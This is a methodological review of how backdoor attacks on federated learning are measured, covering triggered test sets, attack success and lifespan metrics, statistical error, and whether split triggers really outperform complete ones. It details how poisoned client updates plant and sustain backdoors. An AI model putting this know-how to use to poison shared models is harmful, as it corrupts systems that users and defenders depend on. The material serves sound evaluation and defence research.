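### Accuracy recovers while the backdoor fades

The loss of accuracy from a scaled attack is often temporary. Xie and colleagues expected accuracy to drop slightly right after the attack and return to normal within a few rounds. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), which introduced an attack that gives clients different combinations of trigger pieces, likewise describes main-task accuracy dipping during the injection and rebounding over later rounds, while honest updates gradually diluted the backdoor.

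After an attack stops, main-task accuracy can recover faster than the backdoor fades. Honest clients train on the main task in every round, which directly helps restore accuracy. Their data rarely contain the trigger, so they don't train against it, and the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other learning. In Xie and colleagues' single-shot MNIST experiment, the distributed attack still had an 89% success rate 50 rounds after the last injection.

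Sometimes a backdoor barely fades after the attack ends. Attack success on Dao and colleagues' tweet classifier stayed above 95% for the 200 rounds they tracked after the attack. Main-task accuracy, which started at 72.69%, dropped by more than 3% when the attack began but recovered before it ended.

Attack success can also fall and then rise again with no new malicious update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 and traced it to the attacker's low learning rate, which produced a backdoored model very close to the shared model. Most nearby models had no backdoor, so the first honest updates moved the shared model away from the backdoored one. Later training often led back to a backdoored model, because the attack had shifted the shared model in that direction. Xie and colleagues observed the same dip and slow rise on CIFAR-10 with an undivided trigger.

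The server's learning rate, η, also affects the backdoor's timing. Dao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a fixed trigger at several values of η. At higher values, the backdoor took hold faster and reached a higher success rate, but it also faded faster once the attack stopped. At η = 0.1, it developed slowly and lasted longer. The server multiplies malicious and honest updates by the same η, so raising it speeds up both the attack and the recovery.

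## Taking the two measurements correctly

The same attack can look strong or weak depending on which test inputs the evaluator uses, which rounds they average over, and how many times they run the experiment. Some of these choices have a right answer. Where several answers are defensible, a result means little unless the evaluator states which one they used.

### The triggered test set

The evaluator sets aside test data that no client will train on and measures main-task accuracy on an unmodified copy. To measure attack success rate, the evaluator takes a second copy, removes every input whose true label is the target label t, and adds the complete trigger to the rest. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten equal classes, so 9,000 remain in the second copy.

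Definitions of attack success rate do not always explicitly exclude inputs whose true label is the target label, t. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, defines attack success as the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the target label. This implies the exclusion, because an input that truly belongs to t cannot be misclassified as t, but code that only counts how often the model outputs t will include those inputs.

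The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let p be the share of test inputs that truly belong to t, and let a be the share of those that the model labels t when they carry the trigger. Leaving them in gives

measured rate = (1 − p) × attack success rate + p × a

With ten balanced classes, p is 0.1. The clean model in the table of four models would have a measured attack success rate of 10% instead of 0.9%. A backdoored model with a true rate of 95% and a = 99% would have a measured rate of 95.4%. The mistake raises the measured rate by up to ten points when the attack has failed and by almost nothing when it has succeeded, so it mostly makes good defences look worse than they are.

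Counting test samples that already belong to the target class can inflate the attack success rate by at most half a percentage point with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, but by up to 50 points with two balanced classes. *STAIN-FL* sorts surveillance videos into normal and anomalous, and correctly counts only triggered anomalous videos that the model classifies as normal. If the count had included the normal videos, a detector with no backdoor could have had an attack success rate of about 50%.

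The test code has to apply the trigger to the image before normalisation, because an attacker can change only the image. Normalisation subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides the result by a typical spread. With an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25, black goes from 0 to −2 and white from 1 to 2. If the code applies the trigger after normalisation, it can test the wrong trigger. A value of 3 in the normalised image corresponds to a brightness of 1.25, which no camera or image file can produce, and a value of 1, if meant as white, is actually a light grey of 0.75.

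Tables of numbers need the same care. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, studied federated detectors of network intrusions, where each input is a row of traffic statistics. They calculated the averages and spreads for normalisation from the training rows alone, because including the test rows would leak information about them into training. Their trigger adds a fixed amount to the first few features, and attack success depended largely on that amount. Under plain averaging, the success rate was 40% when the amount was 0.5 and about 100% when it was 2 or more. Reports of attack success should therefore include the trigger size.

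### Errors in published code

While building their benchmark, Dao and colleagues found that most of the published attack code they examined adds the trigger after normalisation. They also found a problem in the code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current shared model. The code limits triggered inputs to the range from −2 to 2, but they say normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much weaker once they corrected this.

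However, the right limits depend on the normalisation. In the example above, real images produce values in exactly the range −2 to 2. A safer check is to convert the triggered input back into pixel values and see whether they are valid for an image.

Another error is to test the backdoor on the same dataset used to train it. According to Dao and colleagues, the code for *Neurotoxin* (2022), an attack designed to outlast honest training, did this. A high success rate may then mean only that the model has memorised those examples. The same evaluation tested whether the model misclassified images from one class as one other class, while most papers test images from every class except the target. The two success rates are not comparable, since one class may be much easier to misclassify as the target than the average class.

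Mistakes in a defence's code can also make an attack look more effective than it is. 3DFed, an attack built to evade detection, came with its own version of a defence called DeepSight, which groups similar updates and discards suspicious groups. That version miscalculated the distances between groups and so missed malicious updates it might have caught. Dao and colleagues warn that their own benchmark may contain errors, such as a trigger at the wrong coordinates, which could be spotted by looking at a few saved test images.

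### Success before the attack

Some triggers work even on an unpoisoned model, so the evaluator should run the triggered test before the attack starts. For attacks that optimise their trigger, Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the first malicious update. Their example is IBA, which trains a separate network to generate the trigger. That network had learned to draw patterns resembling features of the target class, which an ordinary classifier responds to. The effect resembles that of a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on most inputs.

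If an attack's success rate is 60% before poisoning and 100% after, the planted backdoor accounts for at most 40 points. Both figures belong in the report, because a rise from 60% to 100% is a different danger from a rise from 0% to 40%. For a fair comparison, an attacker who keeps adjusting the trigger as the model changes should have the same chance to adjust it to a clean model. The best baseline is an unattacked run of the same length, since the clean model's response to the trigger may also change during training.

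The baseline also matters when evaluating defences. IBA reached a 100% attack success rate under seven of the eight aggregation rules that Dao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Part of that success may come from a weakness that honest training produces by itself, which no aggregation rule can filter out.

*Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* (2023) describes the same precaution for a system that predicts users' ratings. Its backdoor experiments include a score measured without an attack, to exclude successes that come from the data.

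At every round for which the evaluator reports attack success, it can also have the model classify the same 9,000 images without the trigger, which takes almost no extra computation. A clean model labels few of these images t. This check reveals a collapsed model that always predicts t, because it labels 100% of the images t with and without the trigger.

### Which rounds to report

Attack success varies from round to round during training, and papers summarize it in different ways. Some report the last round's value. Dao and colleagues report the mean of the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack, along with the highest value in any round. *DOPA* (2025) launches its attacks within the first 50 rounds and averages rounds 51 to 60, so its figure also reflects how well the backdoor survives shortly after the attacks end.

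Results from a single round can be badly unrepresentative. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the last round, the best round and the mean of the last ten. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with plain averaging and scaled malicious updates, the last round showed 87% main-task accuracy and 88% backdoor accuracy, which looks like a successful backdoor. But the means over the last ten rounds were 40% and 57%. Main-task accuracy in the other nine rounds must have averaged about 35%, so stopping training at one of them would probably have left a broken model.

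The peak attack success rate is useful as an upper bound, but it can come from a brief spike. In Dao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a fixed trigger's success rate under the RLR defence peaked at 100% but averaged 11.3% over the last 30 attack rounds.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, propose averaging over the last tenth of training and reporting the spread as well. If training lasts T rounds, m is T/10, and s_r is attack success in round r, their two measures are

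BSA = (1/m) Σ s_r

BSV = √[ (1/m) Σ (s_r − BSA)² ]

where both sums run over the last m rounds. BSA stands for backdoor specificity accuracy and BSV for backdoor specificity variance, although BSV is in fact a standard deviation. They compute the same pair for main-task accuracy.

Suppose that two attacks run for 50 rounds, so that the last tenth is rounds 46 to 50. The percentages are invented.

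| | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | BSA | BSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 82 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 80 | 1.4 |
| Attack B | 98 | 45 | 99 | 60 | 98 | 80 | 23.0 |

Attack B is 20 points better than attack A in the last round, but their means are equal. The spread shows that attack A works about equally well whichever round the server stops in, while attack B's success depends on the round.

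The formula printed by Chen and colleagues starts its sum one round too early, so it adds m + 1 values but divides by m. If attack A had also scored 80% in round 45, the printed formula would give a mean of 96%. The error matters in short runs, but in a run of 2,000 rounds it is only about half a percent of the result.

A measurement window at the end of training suits an attack that continues to the end. If poisoning stops earlier, the same window measures how much of the backdoor remains, and the evaluator should label the result that way.

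### Ideal and practical conditions

Chen and colleagues used these measures to test how much published attacks depend on favourable conditions. They ran six backdoor attacks, including the distributed backdoor attack and model replacement, on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, although only some of the attacks could run on text and tables. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and the server used FedAvg with no defence. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tabular data. They varied the "poison ratio" from 1% to 10%, apparently meaning the share of clients that are malicious rather than the share of poisoned examples in a batch.

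In the ideal setting, every client had the same mix of data, similar hardware and a reliable connection. In the practical setting, the data mix followed a Dirichlet distribution with α at 0.9, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and some updates never arrived. (FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, kept its natural division by writer in both.)

In the ideal setting, several attacks had mean success rates near the maximum on many datasets. The attacks differed more in the practical setting. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger stayed effective, while the distributed attack, model replacement and *Neurotoxin* did far worse at every share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still reached high success rates. Success rates often varied widely even where the mean was high, especially on the image and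 tabular datasets.

The distributed attack on Purchase100, a set of shopping histories sorted into 100 classes, shows why the two measurements have to come from the same rounds. At one share of malicious clients, the attack's mean success rate was high but main-task accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues conclude that such an attack would be hard to hide. The high success rate may also be a result of the collapse, and running the test inputs without the trigger would show whether it was.

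The study provides stronger evidence that conditions matter than it does about which condition matters most. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to random participation and small numbers of attackers. They calculate that about 71 of 100 clients would have to be malicious for a random sample of ten to include at least four malicious clients 99% of the time. But by their definitions, the two settings differ only in data, devices and connections. Attack success also rose and fell erratically as the share of malicious clients grew, which could reflect chance differences between runs as well as real effects.

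### Persistence and lifespan

To measure persistence, the evaluator keeps testing the model as honest clients continue training after the last malicious update. The usual summary is the lifespan, which Dao and colleagues define as the number of rounds after the attack stops that the attack success rate stays above a threshold of 50%.

A backdoor's lifespan can differ greatly even when success during the attack is similar. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, mean success at the end of the attack was 58.2% under plain averaging and 59.5% when the server took the median of the clients' values for each parameter, but the lifespan was 263 rounds under averaging and 6 under the median. How often the attacker participates also affects lifespan. In a text experiment in *Neurotoxin*, having the attacker join every other round instead of every round shortened the lifespan of the paper's attack from 70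 rounds to 51, and that of an ordinary attack from 17 to 11.

The choice of threshold can also create differences in measured lifespan. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under plain averaging, the distributed attack has a lifespan of zero because its success rate peaked at 46.1% and never crossed the threshold. Conversely, an optimised trigger that fools a clean model on 60% of inputs would have an endless lifespan even after the backdoor was gone. A threshold is meaningful only if it is well above the trigger's success rate before the attack.

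*STAIN-FL* gives two conflicting definitions of lifespan. One counts all later rounds in which the attack success rate is above the threshold. The other measures how long the rate takes to fall below the threshold and stay there. The figures below are for an attacker who poisons only some rounds under FedAvg, averaged over five versions of the attack.

| Threshold | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
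| Rounds above the threshold | 3 | 15 | 137 | 336 |
| Rounds until success stays below it | 20 | 20 | 33 | 120 |

The same backdoor lasts for 3 rounds or 336, depending on the threshold. The last two columns seem to contradict each other, because success cannot exceed 25% in 336 rounds if it stays below 25% after 120. The second definition probably uses averages over 20-round windows, since *STAIN-FL* refers to a first measurement window of that length. Success varied by about six points from round to round, so a backdoor averaging 22% would often exceed 25% in single rounds.

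Low thresholds are also risky here because the trigger, poor lighting, makes incidents harder to recognise anyway. A detector that missed a fifth of dark incidents without any attack would never stay below a 20% threshold.

A measured lifespan also cannot exceed the time over which the evaluator measures it. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 rounds after the attack, so their figure of 299 for IBA means "at least 299". Reporting the whole curve of attack success over time, or the success rate at a few fixed times such as 10, 50 and 200 rounds after the attack, avoids most of these problems.

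### The error of each figure

Both measurements are estimates from a finite test set. If the measured rate is r and the test has n inputs, the standard error is

√( r(1 − r) / n )

The standard error is 0.3 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, and 0.5 points for a 50% attack success rate on 9,000 images. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two attacks is too small to show that either is better.

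Smaller tests are much less precise. *STAIN-FL* has 380 test videos, 190 of them anomalous. Even if all 190 carried the trigger, a success rate of 25% would have a standard error of 3.1 points, which makes thresholds of 25% and 20% hard to distinguish. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 30 green cars for their semantic backdoor. Even if all 30 served as test images, a rate of 50% would have a standard error of 9 points.

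Differences between runs are usually a bigger problem than the size of the test set. A seed is the number that fixes an experiment's random choices, such as the initial parameters, how the data is divided and which clients take part in each round. Tusar and Sazid ran each experiment with six seeds. In one experiment, plain averaging gave a mean attack success of 83.7% with a standard deviation of 28.8 points, so the standard error of the mean was about 12 points. Only more runs would reduce this error, not a larger test set.

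Such a wide spread often means that the attack succeeds in some runs and fails in others. Five runs at 95% and one at 25% would give almost exactly the mean and standard deviation above, though no run would be near the mean. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a setting where the parties hold different features of the same people, with attacks that succeeded with one seed failing with another. Listing the result of every run is therefore more informative than giving a mean, and it takes only one line.

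Findings based on too few seeds can disappear when more are run. When Tusar and Sazid went from three seeds to six, attack success against their own defence, RepGuard, rose from 36% to 48% on the most uneven data. On another dataset, a large and statistically significant advantage disappeared.

Comparing two methods on the same seeds removes some of the noise, but six seeds are still few. On the most uneven data, RepGuard's figure was 48% and that of FLTrust, an older defence, was 86%. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.008, but the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, gave 0.06. The smallest two-sided p-value it can give is 0.031 with six pairs and 0.063 with five, so an evaluator using this test at the usual 5% level needs at least six seeds.

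The spread across rounds (BSV) is not a substitute for the spread across seeds. Successive rounds come from the same run, so an attack can have a steady success rate within each run and still succeed in only half of the runs.

### Unbalanced classes

Ordinary accuracy gives the most weight to the most common class. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. Macro-F1 averages each class's F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers for that class that are right and R is the share of that class's examples that the model finds. García-Márquez and colleagues recommend F1 for unbalanced data, or AU-ROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

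The choice of metric can change how well a model appears to perform. On one intrusion dataset, Tusar and Sazid measured 73.9% accuracy under attack with plain averaging, but only 32.0% balanced accuracy and 29.6% macro-F1. The model did well on common traffic but failed on most of the attacks it was supposed to detect.

Accuracy and attack success rate are most misleading when the attacker's target is also the most common class. In NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, another dataset Tusar and Sazid used, 96% of the traffic is benign, and the backdoor makes the model classify malicious traffic as benign. A collapsed model that classified everything as benign would look like an almost perfect backdoor, with 96% accuracy and 100% attack success, but its balanced accuracy over the ten classes would be 10%. The model they trained with plain averaging came close to this, with 99.9% attack success and 15.2% balanced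 accuracy. Much of that attack success may come from the model classifying nearly all traffic as benign, with or without the trigger.

A low attack success rate can mislead in the same way. On a third dataset, NF-ToN-IoT, the rate was 33% with no defence and about 100% with every defence. Tusar and Sazid attribute the 33% rate to a weaker classifier, not to resistance to the attack.

Evaluators should also report attack success by class, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. After the evaluator removes the benign traffic from NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, only 4% of the test inputs remain, and the most common kinds of intrusion dominate the overall rate. Averaging the success rates of the original classes corrects this but gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The rarest class, worms, has five examples in the data. Even if all five were in the test set, a success rate near 50% would have a standard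 error of 22 percentage points, so evaluators should report the number of examples beside each class's rate.

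## Comparing a split trigger with a complete one fairly

An attacker who splits a trigger trains each malicious client on less of it and uses more clients. To measure the effect of splitting alone, an evaluator has to compare the split trigger with the complete one using the same malicious clients. The experiments that introduced the distributed backdoor attack varied both the trigger and the number of malicious clients.

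### The 2020 comparison

Xie and colleagues compared four attackers (three on the loan data), each with one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker who had the complete trigger. To make the comparison fair, they kept the total number of trigger pixels in the attackers' training images nearly equal. The split attack's total was 96.4% of the single attacker's on MNIST and about 99% on the other datasets.

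In the MNIST settings, the split and complete triggers alter the same total number of pixels when each attacker poisons one batch. Four attackers each draw a 4-pixel bar on 20 images, for a total of 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 pixels. The single attacker draws all 16 pixels on 20 images, which is also 320. But the four attackers poison 80 images instead of 20, and the server receives four malicious updates instead of one.

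Because attackers were forced to participate in the multi-round attack, malicious updates on the image datasets made up 40% of each average in the split attack but only 10% in the single-attacker version. The split attack had the higher success rate on all four datasets, and also when the trigger was the logo "ICLR" split into its letters or a pair of glasses split into four parts.

In the one-time attack, each attacker multiplied its update by 100 and submitted it once. On MNIST, the four attackers injected their pieces of the trigger in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker injected the complete trigger in round 18. Both attacks had high success rates immediately afterwards. Fifty rounds later, the split attack's success rate was still 89%, while the single attacker's was 21%. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting a trigger makes the backdoor more persistent.

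The number of injections could also explain this gap. At a scale factor of 100, each injection nearly replaces the shared model with the attacker's own. The split attack made four injections, and the single attacker made one.

### Equal numbers of injections

An appendix to the same paper partly addresses this. Xie and colleagues let the single attacker inject as many times as there were trigger pieces, but with proportionally fewer poisoned images each time. They tried two ways of reducing the number of images.

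One way to make the comparison fairer was to lower the poison ratio of the single attacker, who used the complete trigger. On MNIST, this attacker poisoned 5 images in each batch of 64, compared with 20 for each of the split attackers. The split attack did better on MNIST and the loan data, while the complete trigger did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xie and colleagues suggest that repeated scaling has a larger effect on complex networks, such as those they used for the latter two datasets. However, the split attack scaled its updates just as often on the same networks, so repeated scaling alone cannot explain why the complete trigger did better there.

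The other way was to keep the poison ratio the same and train each of the single attacker's updates on a fraction of its data. The split attack then persisted longer on all three image datasets. But this left an average CIFAR-10 client with only about 125 images per update, too few for model replacement to work well. That shortage may have weakened the complete-trigger attack for reasons unrelated to splitting.

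Xie and colleagues themselves say the test is not totally fair, because one client attacks four times while each split-trigger attacker attacks once. The objection is reasonable for judging how hard the attack is to carry out, but it matters less for judging how splitting the trigger affects the model, because the model receives four malicious updates either way.

### When attackers rarely meet

The multi-round result also relied on forced participation. With 10 of 100 clients sampled at random, all four attackers would meet only about once in 18,700 rounds, because the probability is

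(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.000054

The same kind of calculation gives the probabilities for smaller numbers of attackers.

| Attackers in the round, out of four | Probability | Expected rounds, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 130 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 60 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.005% | 0.01 |

Each attacker still takes part in about 20 of the 200 rounds, so every piece reaches the shared model many times, but the pieces usually arrive one at a time.

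Dao and colleagues compared split and complete triggers under random participation and got the opposite result from Xie and colleagues. Both attacks had the same share of malicious clients and the same poison ratio, and the assembled pieces had as many pixels as the complete trigger. Under plain averaging, mean attack success over the last 30 attack rounds on CIFAR-10 was 37.8% for the split trigger and 58.2% for the complete one. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. The split trigger's success rate on FEMNIST never exceeded 0.8% under any of the eight aggregation rules tested.

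Dao and colleagues blame the loss of simultaneous participation, arguing that the malicious updates no longer form a consistent pattern when the pieces of the trigger arrive in different rounds. They also report, without giving figures, that the split attack became stronger and lasted longer when they forced the attackers to take part in the same round.

Their experiment also differs from the 2020 one in giving the complete trigger as many attackers as the split trigger, and this alone could have reversed the result. The split attack was also weaker when Dao and colleagues had all malicious clients submit scaled updates in a single round, so a lack of simultaneous participation cannot fully explain the reversal.

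### What later papers compared

Lian and colleagues searched three databases in November 2026 and followed up citations to find out whether any study had separated the effect of splitting a trigger from the effect of the number of attackers. They analysed 19 studies of backdoor attacks by several coordinated clients. None compared a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers. Twelve did not report attack success after the malicious updates stopped, so they provide no evidence about persistence. Their search may have missed some studies, and they could not obtain the full text of eight relevant reports.

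Some later attacks widened the imbalance. The one in *Beyond Traditional Threats* needs one malicious client for each non-empty combination of trigger pieces except the complete trigger. With four pieces, that takes 2⁴ − 2 = 14 clients, so comparing it with the original attack also changes the number of attackers from 4 to 14.

Feng, Lai and colleagues, in *SADBA* (2025), treat this growth as a practical problem for the attacker. Nine pieces would require 2⁹ − 2 = 510 clients, and they report that their attack can reduce this minimum by up to 98.2%, which would leave nine clients. But their attack also chooses a trigger position for each image, selects which images to poison and adjusts the malicious clients' training. A higher success rate than earlier attacks therefore does not show how much splitting the trigger contributed.

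Lian and colleagues also examined 15 papers that use the distributed backdoor attack as a standard test, 11 on defences and 4 on attacks. They chose prominent papers, so the sample is not representative. Four do not report how many clients ran the attack, and eight do not report whether those clients were forced into rounds or sampled. Only one states whether the malicious clients scaled their updates.

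The attack has no standard version that readers could use to fill in the missing details. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* includes scaling in its description of the attack. Dao and colleagues classify the attack as pure data poisoning and scale updates only in their single-round tests.

### Counting the attacker's budget

A fair comparison needs a definition of what the two attacks should have in common. Lian and colleagues define the attacker's budget as

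B = (|M|, U, P, Ω, Q)

|M| is the number of malicious clients and U is the number of updates they submit. P is the number of poisoned examples behind those updates. Ω is the updates' total weight in the server's averages, and Q is the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples.

The MNIST settings make the definition concrete. Suppose each attacker trains on one batch and submits one update.

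| Attack | Updates (U) | Poisoned images (P) | Pixels per image | Total pixels (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, complete trigger | 1 | 20 | 16 | 320 |
| Four attackers, complete trigger | 4 | 80 | 16 | 1,280 |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 4 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Four attackers, two overlapping pieces each | 4 | 80 | 8 | 640 |
| Four attackers, complete trigger on a quarter of the images | 4 | 20 | 16 | 320 |

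The 2020 comparison is between the first and third rows, which have only Q in common. The difference between the first and second rows is the resource effect, the change in attack success from adding attackers who all use the complete trigger. The difference between the second and third rows is the composition effect, the change from splitting the trigger among the same attackers.

Lian and colleagues call two attacks update-matched if they have the same U, P and Ω, and pixel-matched if they have the same U and Q. A split trigger cannot match a complete one in both ways. The split attack uses fewer pixels when both attacks poison the same number of images, so the complete-trigger attack must poison fewer images for the pixel counts to match. The second and third rows are update-matched, and the third and last are pixel-matched. Neither kind of matching is the only correct one, so a paper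 has to state which it used.

### More attackers or smaller pieces

Lian and colleagues ran all five of these attacks, along with several variants, in 875 training runs. In the main experiment, the federation had 100 clients, 10 of them sampled per round, with α at 0.5. Each run started from a model trained without an attack. Malicious clients could take part for 200 rounds, then left while honest clients trained for another 100. They did not scale their updates. Within each seed, all the attacks used the same clients, data and sampling sequence.

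The table gives the attack success rate after the 100 honest rounds, averaged over five seeds and always measured with the complete trigger. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. An MLP is a simple, fully connected network. A CNN (convolutional network) detects patterns in small patches of an image, and ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are larger CNNs.

| Data and network | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each | Four attackers, overlapping pieces |
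|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, small CNN | 18.4% | 67.3% | 29.0% | 64.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | 19.0% | 79.3% | 25.3% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 23.7% | 60.8% | 44.3% | 58.8% |

An evaluator who repeated the 2020 design would compare one attacker using the complete trigger with four attackers using one piece each, and find the split attack ahead in all six rows. But when four attackers use the complete trigger, they beat the split attack in four of the six rows. Most of the apparent advantage of splitting comes from the extra attackers.

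Lian and colleagues measured the resource effect in 30 configurations. It was positive in every seed, with averages from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, the highest in a test with 14 attackers. The composition effect ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points in the configurations where both attacks had the same opportunity for tuning.

That condition excludes the large losses of the split attack on the small CNNs. Lian and colleagues had tested 2, 4 and 6 local training passes on a trial seed and chosen the smallest number at which four attackers with the complete trigger reached 90% success. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST that number was 2, which was often too few for the split attack to plant a backdoor. On the small MNIST network, the split attack's success rate at the end of the attack averaged 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points, because it worked in some seeds and failed in others.

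With six passes, the split attack caught up. On the MNIST network, it averaged 1.7 points ahead of the complete trigger at the end of the attack and 8.7 points ahead after 100 honest rounds. The second figure is uncertain, since individual seeds ranged from 21.9 points behind to 21.3 ahead. On Fashion-MNIST, the leads were 0.8 and 4.9 points. Too little local training may also explain why the split attack of Dao and colleagues failed on FEMNIST, where they too used a small convolutional network.

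When the two attacks used the same number of trigger pixels, neither was consistently ahead. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split attack was 5.8 points ahead of four attackers who put the complete trigger on a quarter as many images when the attack ended, but 1.5 points behind after the honest rounds. On the small Fashion-MNIST network with two local passes, it was behind both times, by 30.2 and 22.0 points.

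Lian and colleagues also tested forced participation, with all four attackers in every round for 20 rounds. This gives 80 malicious updates, the average for 200 rounds of random participation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the composition effect was +0.5 points at the end of the attack and −6.0 after the honest rounds, compared with −0.6 and −9.6 under random participation. Simultaneous participation therefore made little difference to the comparison on CIFAR-10. It mattered more on the small Fashion-MNIST network, where it raised the split attack's success at the end of the attack from 40.6% to 78.0%.

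Giving each attacker two overlapping pieces made the split attack more persistent. On CIFAR-10 under random participation, these attackers retained 13 to 14 points more success than attackers with one piece each. They retained about as much as attackers with the complete trigger while using half the pixels. The 14-client scheme beat 14 attackers with the complete trigger by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 after the honest rounds, a small gain compared with the 58.2 points already added by using 14 attackers instead of one.

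### The one-time attack again

The original claim about persistence came from scaled, one-time injections. When Lian and colleagues reran that attack on CIFAR-10, four attackers with one piece each retained 8.5 points more success after 100 honest rounds than one attacker who had injected once. This reproduces the direction of the 2020 result. But four attackers with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than the single attacker. (Both figures come from four seeds, because one run of the single attacker broke down.)

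The split attack trailed the four complete-trigger attackers by 12.8 points. A single attacker who injected the complete trigger four times came within 6.1 points of those four and beat the split attack by about 6.7 points on average. In this setting, an attacker's resources therefore depend mostly on the number of malicious updates, not on how many separate clients send them.

The replication by Lian and colleagues left out the MNIST experiment, where the gap was 68 points, and used different learning rates. When Xie and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of injections on MNIST, the split attack still did better. Splitting may therefore have contributed to the MNIST result, even though it reduced persistence on CIFAR-10.

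### What a model learns from pieces

Dao and colleagues describe a split backdoor as one that activates only when all the necessary fragments are present. Testing only the complete trigger cannot confirm this, so Lian and colleagues measured attack success for all 15 possible combinations of the four pieces.

Models trained on separate pieces usually responded to a single piece. The median success rate of the best piece was 86% of the complete trigger's success rate. In models trained on the complete trigger by four attackers, the figure was 19%. Adding the other three pieces to the best one raised the success rate by a median of 13.2 percentage points after split training and 76.0 percentage points after training on the complete trigger.

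Lian and colleagues define necessary composition as at least 80% success with the complete trigger and at most 20% with every smaller combination. None of the 60 models trained on separate pieces met this definition. In 19 of them, one piece alone reached 80%. In another 24, the complete trigger reached 80% and no single piece did, but some smaller combination exceeded 20%. In the remaining 17, the complete trigger stayed below 80%. No model trained on the complete trigger met the definition either.

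A simplified model shows why this happens. Suppose each bar adds points to the target label's score, and the classifier outputs that label if the total exceeds 10. Attackers who train on the complete trigger only need the four bars to exceed 10 together, so 4 points per bar is enough, and a single bar doesn't trigger the backdoor. An attacker with one piece trains on images containing only that piece, so its bar has to exceed 10 alone. If each bar is worth 11 points, any single bar triggers the backdoor, and the complete trigger scores 44 even though no client trained on it.

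Averaging with honest updates may reduce each bar to, say, 6 points, so that any single bar fails but two together succeed. This is consistent with an example from Xie and colleagues, in which no single bar made the model classify a handwritten 4 as a 2, but all four together did. They also found that the complete trigger could have a high success rate even when some of its pieces had low ones. Such examples show that the pieces reinforce each other, but not that the backdoor needs all of them.

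A split attack has several triggers to test. None of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues examined reported attack success for individual pieces, so they don't show whether their models would respond to a single piece. Testing every combination of four pieces means running the triggered test set 15 times instead of once, but it requires no extra training.

### Where the pieces are

The results so far use the original attack's layout, with all the bars close together near the top-left corner. Lian and colleagues also moved the bars apart on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and the composition effect changed sign.

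| Layout | Composition effect after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|
| Original, 3 pixels apart | −9.6 points |
| 8 pixels apart | +3.8 points |
| One piece in each corner of the image | +16.6 points |

Moving the trigger pieces to the corners raised the split attack's success rate by 28.5 points but changed the complete trigger's by only 2.3 points. The split attack's lead grew from 7.1 to 16.6 points after the attack stopped. Its lead over four attackers with the same total number of trigger pixels was 29.0 points.

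When its pieces were in the corners, the split attack also beat the complete trigger in every seed on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11 (by 10.0 points after the honest rounds), on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 (18.5 points) and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs (2.6 points). The corner-split backdoor was also harder to remove with one method of repairing a finished model.

It is still unclear why placing the bars in the corners helps, but one possible explanation is that convolutional networks detect patterns in small neighbourhoods. In the original layout, an attacker trains on one bar surrounded by ordinary image content, but the complete trigger used in testing has three other bars nearby. The network may respond less strongly to the crowded bar than to the isolated one. When the bars are in the corners, each has the same surroundings in training and testing. Attackers with the complete trigger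 train and test on the same arrangement in either layout, which would explain why moving the bars hardly affected them.

Lian and colleagues did not test this explanation. Moving the bars to the corners also changed their distance from the image's edges, so the gain could come from their new positions rather than the space between them.

Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. With one piece in each corner, their split attack had low success on all three image datasets, both immediately and after further rounds. They suggested that the model could not recognise a trigger whose parts were so far apart because convolutions work locally. Their explanation assumes that the model must recognise the whole trigger, but the piece-level results show that it usually does not have to.

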